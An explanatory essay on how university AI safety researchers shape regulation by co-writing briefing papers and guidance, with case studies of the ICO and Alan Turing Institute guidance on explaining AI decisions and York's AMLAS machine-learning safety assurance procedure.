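# How academic AI safety researchers try to influence regulation by co-writing briefing papers and guidance

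## What these documents are and how their influence can be shown

AI safety researchers study how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or a loss of human control. Some university researchers in the field also try to shape regulation, partly by writing documents with practitioners, meaning the people who make the rules, apply them or work under them, such as a regulator's officials, clinicians, safety engineers or a company's policy staff. The two most important kinds of document are briefing papers, which set out a problem, with options or recommendations, for people making a public decision, and guidance, which explains to people under a legal duty how to meet it.

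It is hard to establish whether such a document changes anything, because a recommendation from a university paper can appear in a law for reasons other than the paper's influence. To judge that influence, one has to know who wrote the document, at what stage it entered the rule-making process, and what would count as an effect.

### From statute to technical standard

A rule usually begins as a statute, a law that a legislature passes. Statutes tend to be broad. For example, legislators may require companies to report "serious incidents" without specifying which incidents are serious. In the US, Congress often leaves such details to a federal agency, in part because agencies have the technical expertise to settle them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. The agency publishes a notice of its proposed rule in the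 Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites written comments from anyone, typically for at least 30 days. Officials must review the comments and may change the proposal. They then publish the final rule with their responses to the comments and a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. In most cases, the rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. If a rule is "significant", a White House office called OIRA reviews both the proposed and final versions before the agency publishes them. A valid rule of this kind binds people and courts as firmly as the statute does, though Congress can overturn it and a court can strike it down.

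Guidance ranks below statutes and regulations. In it, an agency explains how it interprets them and how it plans to use its discretion, for example which violations it will pursue first. An agency may issue guidance without inviting public comments, so it can act faster. Guidance generally isn't binding, but calling a document guidance doesn't guarantee that. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) contrasts two documents from the US Environmental Protection Agency. In one, the agency told its staff to recommend limits on mining permits. A federal appeals court declined to review it because state authorities could ignore it and it didn't require companies to do anything. The other carried the usual disclaimer that it was not binding, but it required state authorities to correct weak monitoring through the terms of companies' permits. The same court held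 that it could review this document because it had legal consequences.

Companies may also feel pressure to follow guidance that nobody can enforce. For that reason, *Guidance Documents*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, a federal body that studies agency procedure), advises agencies to say prominently that guidance does not bind the public, and to avoid "must" except when describing something a statute or regulation requires.

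According to the European Union's *Types of legislation*, an EU regulation applies in full in every member country, while a directive sets a goal that each country must reach. The EU AI Act is a regulation. It places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. The Act states these duties briefly, and a code of practice gives more detailed guidance in the form of commitments that a company can sign and use to show that it complies. Under Article 56 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the AI Office (part of the European Commission) and a board of national representatives assess whether a code covers the legal duties. The Commission may approve a code and give it general validity across the Union.

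A technical standard is a specification that experts agree on in a standards body. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but in the EU it can carry more legal weight than a code of practice. The passage of the AI Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces lets companies rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. A company that follows a European harmonised standard should gain a "presumption of conformity" once officials have published the standard and found it suitable, meaning that regulators initially assume the company complies. Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), notes that following the code brings no such presumption. A company may also ignore the code and prove its compliance by other adequate means.

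The more legal force a document has, the less precise it tends to be. A statute binds everyone but may give engineers little direction on their daily work. Guidance and standards may provide that detail without being binding. Researchers who want to change practice therefore have reason to write for the bodies that issue guidance and standards, as well as for legislators.

### What goes into a briefing paper, and what into guidance

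A briefing paper usually opens with a summary for people who will read only that part, then states the problem, presents the evidence and sets out options or recommendations. The short form is called a policy brief. In *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012) define it as a concise document that stands alone, concentrates on one policy issue and presents the evidence without jargon. They add that nobody has shown any single format to be best, and that how-to manuals disagree on whether a brief should stay neutral or include the writer's opinion.

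Surveys of policymakers do not settle whether policy briefs are useful either. In one that Beynon and colleagues cite, 79 per cent of respondents considered briefs valuable, though critics said some questions were leading. In another, across Africa, Latin America and Asia, respondents placed briefs among the least useful forms of information and preferred meetings and advice from individual experts. Beynon and colleagues then ran a trial, one of the few that test briefs directly.

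In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke uses what have become well-known terms in the debate over expert neutrality. An issue advocate tries to narrow the available choices, often to one, while an honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify the choices or add to them. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists flights without picking one. The decision-maker then narrows the list by his or her own preferences and values, according to the definition that Adler (2007) quotes in *Devaluing Science*. Pielke also describes a pure scientist, who stays out of policy altogether, and a science arbiter, who answers a decision-maker's factual questions. According to a review in American Scientist, the first two roles reflect different ideas of democracy: in one, experts join the contest of interest groups, and in the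 other, they set out the options so that those in charge can choose.

Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as if it followed from science alone. Authors who recommend in a briefing paper that AI companies report incidents within 15 days are advocates, and honest ones if they say which values and trade-offs led them to that recommendation. They would come closer to brokering if they compared 3, 15 and 30 days and gave the drawbacks of each, though they would still have chosen which periods to compare.

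Unlike a brief, guidance normally states the duty, breaks it into steps, works through examples and lists the records to keep. For an incident-reporting duty, the writers would quote the legal requirement, explain who inside the company decides whether an event qualifies, describe a few events that do and don't qualify, and list the logs that an inspector may later ask to see. The reader is a compliance officer or an engineer who has to carry out the duty, while the reader of a brief is a legislator, an adviser or an official who has to make a decision. A brief on a bill loses most of its value once the vote is over, whereas guidance usually follows the law and stays in use for years, through several revisions. A brief is meant to influence a decision and guidance is meant to change conduct, so evidence of influence on a decision does little to show that conduct changed.

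### Who holds the pen

Co-authors share both the writing of a text and responsibility for it. In the simplest case, academics and practitioners write a document together and all put their names to it. They may do this without being asked, in which case they can say what they like, but officials are free to ignore them.

When a government or regulator commissions a report from researchers, someone in office has already decided that the subject matters and will probably read the report. The commissioning body also chose the question and the authors, perhaps with an idea of what they would say. If a law later resembles the report, an observer has to consider how much of the law's content officials wanted before they commissioned the report.

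Academics sometimes go further and draft a text that will appear under an official body's authority, as part of a procedure that body controls. The link between the academics and the official text is then direct and easy to document. But they have less freedom, because officials, governments and companies may all demand changes before publication, and the final wording may be a compromise that none of the drafters would have written alone.

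A researcher who sends a public comment, attends a workshop or reads a draft has been consulted but is not an author, because somebody else decides what to do with their views. While conversations between co-authors usually leave no record, consultation leaves dated submissions that outsiders can compare with the final text, as researchers have done with public comments on AI.

Co-writing documents with practitioners also raises the problem of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that capture is predictable. A few firms with a lot at stake have strong reasons to work on a rule, while millions of consumers each have too little at stake to have much reason to do so. Capture can happen without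 corruption, because firms may know more than the regulator does, hire its staff and supply staff to it, or influence which questions come up for discussion.

This applies fairly strongly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the companies that build them know things about them that outsiders do not. A co-author from such a company brings knowledge that academics need, but also has an interest that they should disclose. An academic without ties to the industry can reduce the regulator's dependence on it more than one whose funding or data comes from these companies, but a reader of the finished document often cannot tell which kind of academic wrote it. Pielke advises leaving honest brokering to committees with standing and good links to policymakers, since any one expert has biases and gaps in their knowledge. Co-authors with genuinely different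 backgrounds and interests may provide some of the same benefit.

### Five degrees of effect

Claims that a document "influenced policy" can mean at least five things, and they differ a great deal in strength:

1. Somebody in the intended audience read the document.
2. An official text or a decision-maker cited it.
3. Its content was taken up, so that a definition, threshold or procedure from it reappears in a bill, a rule or guidance.
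4. That content became binding.
5. The decision differed from the one that officials would otherwise have made.

The first four can leave traces. The fifth depends on what officials would have decided without the document, which nobody can observe directly. The degrees also do not always occur in order. For example, drafters may borrow a paragraph without citing its source. A document's largest effect may also be to keep a bad clause out of the law, which would not be visible in the final text.

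Scholars of research use have built similar ladders. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) asked Canadian social scientists what had happened to their work over the previous five years, and 1,229 gave usable answers. It counted scholars as passing a stage if they reported that it happened at least "sometimes".

| Stage reported by the scholar | Number passing | Share of 1,229 |
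|---|---:|---:|
| Sent results to practitioners | 868 | 71% |
| Practitioners read and understood them | 800 | 65% |
| Practitioners cited the work | 630 | 51% |
| Practitioners made efforts to adopt the results | 534 | 43% |
| Results influenced choices and decisions | 460 | 37% |
| Results led to applications | 412 | 34% |

The largest loss came at the start, where 361 scholars did not send their results to anyone. The study also bears on co-authoring. Links with users, such as informal contacts and committee work, predicted whether scholars would send their results and whether practitioners would read them, but not the higher stages. Users' receptiveness predicted those stages, up to and including influence on decisions. This suggests that personal contact gets a document read, but what happens afterwards depends more on whether its readers want it. The evidence is weak, however, because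 scholars reported on their own influence, nobody asked the officials, and only 38 per cent of those surveyed gave usable replies. Scholars also could not know what a decision would have been without their report.

The ladder also leaves out what officials were doing with the research. The standard terms for this come from Carol Weiss, a US scholar of how governments use evidence. Instrumental use means applying research directly to a decision. Landry and colleagues define it strictly, as use that leads to decisions "that would not have been made otherwise", which is the fifth degree. Conceptual use means that research changes how people understand a problem, without settling any particular decision. Symbolic use means citing research to support a position already held. The labels vary a little. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice*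 (2015) uses "tactical", "political" and "symbolic" as names for the same thing. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) attributes tactical use to Weiss and reports that other scholars add a separate symbolic or ritual category. The Council also lists imposed use, where a law obliges officials to apply research.

Weiss's uses and the five degrees together show why citations are such poor evidence of influence. A minister who has already chosen a policy may cite a briefing paper in a speech and attach it to a bill that becomes law. The paper then scores well on the first four degrees, even though it may not have affected the decision. Another paper may have a real effect without ever being cited, if it teaches officials to think of AI failures as they think of air accidents and two years later they write an incident-reporting rule without remembering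 where the idea came from. Weiss thought the second pattern was more common. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes her line that officials use research less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". She also saw a drawback, which is that ideas that spread slowly and indirectly often arrive oversimplified or wrong.

In practice the three uses overlap. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004), in *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*, surveyed 833 government officials and found that all three played a significant part at once. The National Research Council doubts that officials can separate the uses when explaining their own actions. Some studies focus on one use. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, ran survey experiments with US education officials and focused on instrumental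 use because federal law requires education leaders to adopt policies shown to improve student results.

### One invented example: the 15-day deadline

Suppose two academics and a former safety inspector publish a policy brief in March recommending that developers of frontier models report serious incidents to a regulator within 15 days. In October a legislator introduces a bill with a 15-day deadline, and the university's press office announces that its research has shaped the law.

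The drafters may have read the brief, found the argument for 15 days convincing and adopted it. But the number in both documents may come from an older rule, such as a 15-day deadline for reporting faulty medical devices. Or the drafters may have settled on 15 days before they read the brief, and welcomed a university paper that supported their choice.

The first tool for telling these apart is text tracing, which means comparing successive drafts and outside submissions to find where a provision came from. A match is stronger evidence of copying when it is less likely to occur by chance. Suppose drafters who had never seen the brief would choose 15 days 40% of the time, because the period is common, and drafters copying from the brief would always choose it. The match is then only 2.5 times as likely if the drafters copied. Suppose the brief also starts the clock when any employee or contractor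 first suspects an incident, an odd provision that independent drafters would include 2% of the time and copiers would always include. If the bill has that provision too, that match is 50 times as likely if the drafters copied. Peculiar wording shared by both documents is therefore much stronger evidence than a shared round number, and a shared mistake is the best evidence of all.

Proof of copying does not settle the fifth degree, whether the brief made a difference. On the same invented figures, drafters who certainly took "15 days" from the brief would have written 15 days anyway with probability 0.4, so the brief made a difference to the deadline with probability 0.6. The probability that it made a difference to the clock's odd starting point is 0.98. The academics therefore have a stronger case for claiming credit for that obscure clause than for the deadline in the press release.

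Other evidence helps to separate the three stories:

| Evidence | The brief caused it | Both used the older rule | The drafters had already decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts from before March | A different deadline, or none | May go either way | 15 days already there |
| Wording around the number | Follows the brief | Follows the medical-device rule | Follows the drafters' own earlier text |
| Notes and emails | Drafters discuss the brief, then fix the number | Drafters discuss the older rule | The brief first appears after the number, often in publicity |
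| Alternatives on the table | Drafters drop another period after reading the brief | Drafters treat the older rule as the default | No discussion of alternatives after January |

Much of this material stays private. Interviews can fill some gaps, but interviewees have reasons to overstate the academics' influence. Academics like to have had influence, and a bill's sponsor likes to have academic support. Interviewees may also misremember, and the William T. Grant Foundation points out that officials sometimes use research without knowing it.

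Co-authoring can obscure who influenced whom, which the table does not capture. If the former inspector had lunch with the bill's drafters in February and heard that they were leaning towards 15 days, the brief may have taken the number from them. Text tracing would still show the brief appearing first, so an observer would wrongly conclude that the bill took the number from the brief. Closer ties between co-authors and decision-makers make influence more plausible but its direction harder to establish.

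Comparing the legislature with a similar one that never received the brief would help, though no two legislatures are alike in every respect that matters. A better method is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose which officials receive a brief, then compare what the two groups believe or do. The group without the brief provides an estimate of what the other group would have believed or done without it. This works for a few hundred officials answering the same question, but not for a single bill that one legislature passes once.

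## The UK data regulator and the Alan Turing Institute write guidance on explaining AI decisions

In May 2020 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the national institute for data science and AI, published *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about people. The Turing's name is on the official text, but it is harder to tell what its researchers contributed or whether organisations now explain their decisions better.

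### From a government request to a draft

In October 2017, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti published an independent review of how to grow the UK's AI industry. They recommended that the ICO and the Turing develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. The government agreed, and in its AI Sector Deal of April 2018 it gave the two bodies the job of writing guidance. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) recounts this history and describes the research that followed.

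The ICO first worked with a patient-safety research centre at the University of Manchester to commission two citizens' juries, in which ordinary people hear evidence on a question for several days and then answer it. The organisers chose 36 jurors, 18 in Coventry and 18 in Manchester, to match England's population by gender, age, ethnicity and education. They also checked that the jurors' views on automation matched those in a national survey. The ICO says each jury sat for five days in February 2019, though HeRC, a health research centre, dates them to February and March.

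Four experts spoke to each jury on the first two days. One described the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, one explained the law, and the other two argued for putting accuracy first and for putting explanations first. Jurors then considered four invented cases: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys for transplant, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution. In each case they chose among three systems:

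- System A was 75% accurate and came with a full explanation.
- System B was 85% accurate and came with a partial explanation.
- System C was 95% accurate and came with no explanation.

In the stroke and kidney cases, most jurors chose System C. In the hiring and rehabilitation cases, they mostly chose A or B, because people could use an explanation to challenge a decision, do better next time or check for bias. No juror wanted explanations in every context, and only one wanted AI decisions explained where humans would not normally explain theirs.

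The design probably pushed jurors towards accuracy. In 1,000 stroke cases, System C would make 50 mistakes and System A 250, but System C would give no explanation to help anyone notice its mistakes. The ICO acknowledged that its questions may have encouraged jurors to think as members of the majority who get a correct decision. It also acknowledged the objection that the trade-off is false, because developers can find ways to explain highly accurate systems. The juries therefore provide decent evidence that people want explanations more in some settings than in others, but much weaker evidence that patients would give up explanations for accuracy.

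In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing held three roundtables in London, one for data scientists, one for executives, and one for lawyers, consultants and data protection officers. The private sector had 43 places, public bodies nine and the third sector five. Executives thought cost was a bigger obstacle than technology, and that some organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse. Participants wanted the guidance to separate legal requirements from good practice, and generally agreed that it should not be too prescriptive. Their preference for less prescriptive guidance deserves some suspicion, because companies have an interest in loose guidance.

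### What the consultation changed

The two bodies planned to consult on a full draft in summer 2019 and publish the final text that autumn. They released the draft in December instead, with a deadline of 24 January 2020 for responses. The ICO (2020) counted 68 responses, including 42 to its online survey. The private sector submitted 33 of the 68.

In the survey, 34 of 39 respondents found the draft's principles helpful, and 26 of 29 thought they could feasibly produce the policies it described. But half did not feel confident about training staff to interpret an AI system's output, and several mistook good practice for a legal requirement. The draft had encouraged that mistake by using "will need to" in some of its advice to organisations, which is the kind of wording ACUS advises US agencies to avoid.

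| Complaint or request | Response from the ICO and the Turing |
|---|---|
| The legal status is unclear | Changed the wording |
| Organisations would have to disclose everything listed | Clarified that they should consider each item but need not include it |
| The draft neglects organisations that buy AI systems | Added advice for them |
| The steps are in the wrong order for some organisations | Renamed them "tasks" and allowed other orders |
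| The advice on training staff is too short | Expanded it |
| Discuss the trade-off between accuracy and explanation | Declined, and left it to the ICO's separate work on auditing AI |
| Cover laws for particular sectors | Listed some, and referred readers to the regulators concerned |

The ICO built two citizens' juries around the trade-off, so its omission from the guidance is odd. It is unclear how much the juries shaped the rest. The ICO said in 2020 that the guidance's types of explanation were based on jurors' responses. But a year earlier it had written that nobody asked jurors about the content or format of explanations, and that someone still had to work out which types would serve the purposes jurors cared about. Those purposes, such as challenging a decision or changing one's behaviour, reappear in the final text. The list of types looks more like the writers' own work, but neither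 document records who drafted what.

### The duties behind the guidance

The finished guidance has three parts. The first covers definitions, the law and the types of explanation, the second covers how to produce explanations, and the third covers roles, policies and record-keeping inside an organisation. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* states that the guidance is neither a statutory code of practice nor a comprehensive guide to complying with data protection law.

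The legal duties behind it come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU. The strictest of them apply to decisions that a machine makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as a decision on a loan. The ICO's *Legal framework* interprets these provisions:

- **Articles 13 and 14** require organisations to tell people that they make such decisions, and to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.
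- **Article 15** lets people ask for the same information.
- **Article 21** lets people object to profiling in certain circumstances.
- **Article 22**, in the version in force in 2020, gave people a right not to be subject to such decisions, with exceptions. Where an exception applied, they could still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.
- **Article 35** requires an impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data.

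The GDPR expressly mentions a person's right to an explanation of a decision about them only in Recital 71, which is part of its non-binding introductory text. The ICO argued that the right is implicit in Articles 15 and 22, because people need an explanation to contest a decision. For decisions that also involve a human, the ICO relied on the GDPR's general principles of fairness, transparency and accountability, and concluded that, under data protection law, organisations should still explain them. This is the guidance's most ambitious conclusion, since it covers any AI-assisted decision that uses personal data.

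### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan and no employee looks at her application. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation, though the bank would not have to give her all six. Each type can cover the process (how the bank designed and runs the system) or the outcome (what happened in her case).

| Type | What the bank could tell her |
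|---|---|
| Rationale | Why it refused her |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which information about her it used, and where that came from |
| Fairness | How it checks for bias, and whether it treated her like similar applicants |
| Safety and performance | How it tests the system's accuracy and reliability |
| Impact | How it considered the effects of its decisions on applicants and society |

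Project explAIn's *Explaining decisions made with AI* sets out six tasks for explaining an AI decision. The first is to choose which types of explanation to put first, based on the setting and the effect on the person. Someone refused a loan will probably want to challenge the decision or improve her chances, so the bank might start with the rationale, responsibility and data explanations.

Second, the bank collects and prepares its data so that it can explain its decisions later. If it records where each item came from, it can show her that the missed payments on her file came from a credit agency, and she can check whether they are hers.

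The third task is to build the system so that staff can extract the reasons for a result. Suppose the bank uses a simple points system. Every applicant starts at 600 and needs 560. She loses 70 points for two missed payments and 40 for a low income, and gains 20 for living at the same address for eight years:

600 − 70 − 40 + 20 = 510

Without the missed payments, she would have scored 580 and got the loan. Removing only the deduction for income would have given her 550, which is still too low. The bank can therefore accurately tell her that the missed payments alone were enough to change the result. With a more opaque model, it would need supplementary tools to estimate how much each factor mattered, and it would have to check that the estimates were right.

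In the fourth task, the bank translates the result into plain reasons. Telling her "You missed two payments last year, and we would have approved the loan if you hadn't" would help her more than "Your score was 510." The bank should also consider how a statistical result applies to her, for instance if she missed the payments while she was in hospital.

Fifth, the bank trains the staff who will use the system or review its decisions. They should not automatically accept the score, or ignore it because they distrust software. The last task is to build and present the explanation. The bank could put the main reason and a contact for human review at the top of her letter, say how long a review takes, and offer more detail on request.

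### Who has used it

Public bodies have circulated the guidance fairly widely. NHS England's *Explaining decisions made with AI* presents it as a resource for health care, and a UK government web page, also titled *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2025), directs readers to it. According to the law firm Wiggin, when the ICO restructured its general AI guidance, it added a chapter on transparency but left the main treatment to the guidance it had written with the Turing. David Leslie, the Turing ethics fellow who had chaired the data scientists' roundtable, sent the full text to the US standards agency NIST as a comment on a draft report.

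On the scale of five degrees, these references reach the second, citation by officials, and the ICO's reliance on the text in its later guidance comes close to the third. The evidence on audits is limited to a plan. Hubbard (2019) wrote for the ICO, in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, that the guidance would inform how the ICO assesses organisations. That was almost a year before the final version appeared, so it doesn't show that auditors later used the guidance or that the ICO relied on it in an enforcement decision. The guidance's effect on the people it was meant to help is also unproven, but a researcher could test it by comparing refusal letters that banks sent before and after May 2020.

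### The law changes under the guidance

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed one of the main provisions that the guidance interprets. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The law previously prohibited significant decisions made by machine alone, with narrow exceptions. It now permits more of them and relies on safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO as describing the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

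The *Legal framework* chapter still describes the old Article 22. A bank that relied on the chapter might wrongly conclude that it needed one of the old exceptions before software could refuse a loan. In a notice on *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the ICO warns that the guidance is under review because of the Act and may change.

In March 2026 the ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance about automated decisions, which closed on 29 May. The ICO (2026) explained that the draft updates its existing guidance on automated decisions and profiling, which is separate from the guidance it wrote with the Turing. The final version was still unpublished in November, when the contents page of the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the regulator's AI and automated-decision guidance as "forthcoming". By then a new body, the Information Commission, had taken over the ICO's functions, as the Department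 for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2026) announced on 30 September.

Under regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026, the Information Commissioner must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code will have more legal weight than the 2020 guidance, because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases and the regulator will have to consider it in enforcement. It is expected no earlier than 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator was still gathering evidence for the code in November. So in late 2026 the 2020 guidance remains useful on how to write an explanation, but readers need a newer source for the law on automated decisions.

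### What researchers give up by writing with a regulator

The *Explaining decisions made with AI Workbook*, which the Turing wrote to accompany the guidance, describes the guidance as "co-produced", a term academics in health research often use for work they do jointly with the people who will use it or be affected by it. In *The dark side of coproduction*, Oliver, Kothari and Mays (2019) argue that supporters of the practice rarely consider its drawbacks. These include damage to the research, a slower and more difficult process, professional and personal risks for those involved, and harm to scholarship more widely, for instance if researchers come to look less independent. They advise researchers to decide what they want coproduction to achieve before choosing it, and to check afterwards whether it did.

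Williams and colleagues (2020) reply in *Lost in the shadows* that this definition of coproduction is too broad, because it includes almost any collaboration. They also object that the critics neglect the democratic reasons for sharing power with patients and marginalised people, and that they blame coproduction for bad practice that universities encourage. However, they accept that concerns about researchers working with practitioners are legitimate. Their defence is fairly persuasive for research with patients, but less so for a partnership between a national institute and a regulator, neither of which is marginalised. The democratic argument applies best to the citizens' juries, whose members did not write the guidance.

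The ICO and Turing guidance shows some of these drawbacks. It took 25 months from the Sector Deal to publication, and its central legal provision lasted less than six years after that. The researchers also had to fit the text to the regulator's remit, which is partly why it has little on other regulators' laws. The effect on independence is harder to observe, because outsiders cannot see which arguments the researchers dropped in private. A researcher who has co-signed a regulator's reading of the law is also in an awkward position to criticise that reading later.

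In return, the Turing's researchers got the regulator's own interpretation of the law, published under its name, which they could not have produced alone. It is less clear whether the ICO needed them. It had already published a paper on AI and data protection in 2017, and its own research fellow was developing a method for auditing AI, so it would probably have issued some guidance on explanations anyway. The six types of explanation are less likely to have appeared without the Turing, since they are more distinctive than anything the law required. A group at the University of York instead published guidance on AI safety without a regulator's name on it.

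## York's safety guidance and its uptake in British health care

From 2018 to 2023 the University of York ran the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which studied how engineers can show that robots, self-driving vehicles and other autonomous systems are safe. York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that funds safety research, paid £12 million for it. AMLAS, the programme's guidance on machine learning, did not have the authority of a regulator's signature, unlike the guidance the Turing wrote with the ICO. But NHS Digital, which was then responsible for the safe use of technology in England's health service, tried AMLAS with two manufacturers and published a supplement to it.

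According to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, the programme funded 26 demonstrator projects, published 169 peer-reviewed papers and trained more than 1,000 people. It also contributed to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications. The demonstrators tried out safety methods in settings including an ambulance service, a fruit farm and a mine.

York continues the work through the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes a £10 million partnership and lists a £13.9 million grant for 2017 to 2028, a period that also covers the earlier programme. The Centre's director, John McDermid, has reviewed a UK government paper on the risks of frontier AI and given evidence to a House of Lords committee, which are both forms of consultation rather than authorship.

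### One pedestrian, six stages

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and defence already write them, but machine learning makes them harder to write. Programmers of ordinary software work from a detailed specification, and a reviewer can check the code against it. Developers of a machine-learning system instead supply examples from which the software learns, so data replaces much of the specification (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

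AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a procedure for building the safety case while developers build the software. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide it into six stages and 17 activities. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a template argument with their own evidence. They draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom. Templates save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous.

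One of the guidance's examples is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In the account below, the 50-metre and 10 per cent rules come from the guidance, and the other numbers are invented.

Before stage 1 of AMLAS, engineers have to identify the hazards of the whole car and decide what level of risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts or existing regulations to set that level, so a company cannot learn it from AMLAS.

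In Stage 1, which sets the scope, the engineers work out what the machine-learning component must do to keep the car safe. For example, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. The engineers also describe the roads, the sensors and the rest of the car. If a radar independently detects pedestrians, the engineers can demand somewhat less of the camera software.

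In stage 2 the engineers turn this into requirements they can measure. The software draws a box around each pedestrian it detects, and no box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would contain the whole person. If the smallest box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the limits are 44 and 110, so a box of 43 by 112 fails because it is too tall. Software that never detects anyone would meet this requirement, because it draws no boxes. The engineers therefore need a second requirement, perhaps that the software misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at 50 metres. Stage 2 also includes checking the measurable requirements against the original one, and the engineers should catch gaps like this when they do so.

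Stage 3 concerns the data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the crossing, that could mean pictures from the kind of camera the car uses, taken at night and in rain as well as in sunshine, with the boxes drawn correctly. The pictures should also include enough children and wheelchair users for the software to learn to recognise them.

In stage 4 the developers train, test and adjust the model, and log their choices. If they make the model more sensitive, it will overlook fewer pedestrians, but the car may brake for shadows and be hit from behind. The log should let a reviewer see why the developers accepted one balance of errors over another.

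Stage 5 is verification, which uses data the developers have not had access to. Engineers need at least one check for each requirement, either a test or a mathematical proof about the model's behaviour. Testing can require a lot of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, engineers need roughly 3,000 independent tests without a miss, because a model that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). Three thousand frames of the same 20 people would not be enough, because the results would not be independent.

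In stage 6, the engineers install the model in the car and test it in realistic situations. A slow onboard computer might add half a second's delay, during which a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres. The car might then no longer stop in time, even though the model is as accurate as before. After a failure at any stage, the engineers may have to return to an earlier one, for example to collect more pictures taken at night.

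Practitioners in the car industry were involved early, when Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, a team from Bosch and York, applied an earlier version of the process to pedestrian detection. A separate team later used AMLAS on an emergency braking system in a simulator, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) reports that the process generates 34 pieces of safety evidence. Engineers outside York can evidently follow the instructions, though 34 documents for one component is a lot for a small company to produce.

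### What two manufacturers made of it

York's guidance reached health care through SAFR, a project the York programme funded. NHS Digital worked on it with the standards body BSI and the consultancy Human Factors Everywhere. Shakir Laher, a safety engineer at NHS Digital, led a review of AMLAS with two manufacturers. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. One manufacturer had built a tool that helps radiologists decide whether to recall a patient after a mammogram. The tool would replace one of the two people who currently read each image. The other manufacturer predicted which patients were most likely to need unplanned hospital care, so that the company's staff could coach them.

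Each manufacturer attended three one-hour online workshops. The researchers went through AMLAS stage by stage, asking how it compared with what the company already did.

| Stage | What the manufacturers already did | What the review found missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Considered how the tool's output affects the clinical pathway | A clear link from performance figures to the safety of the whole system |
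| 2. Requirements | Set targets, such as rates of cancer detection and recall | Targets derived from system-level safety requirements |
| 3. Data | Kept some data back for testing | Explicit safety requirements for the data |
| 4. Learning | Trained, tested and adjusted models repeatedly | A development log used for safety |
| 5. Verification | Tested models, in one case again at each new hospital site | In AMLAS itself, an explicit check for bias against groups of patients |
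| 6. Deployment | In one case, froze the model and monitored it | In AMLAS itself, enough detail on monitoring and later changes |

The most important finding is that both manufacturers largely inferred safety from accuracy. The breast-screening company said the two were difficult to separate, though it accepted that safety also depended on how hospitals used the tool. To see the danger, suppose a tool finds 874 of 950 common cancers and 20 of 50 cancers of a rare type. Its overall detection rate of 89.4 per cent hides a rate of 40 per cent for patients with the rare type. Under AMLAS, a manufacturer would have to justify its choice of measure by the harm it wants to prevent, and would be more likely to notice the problem.

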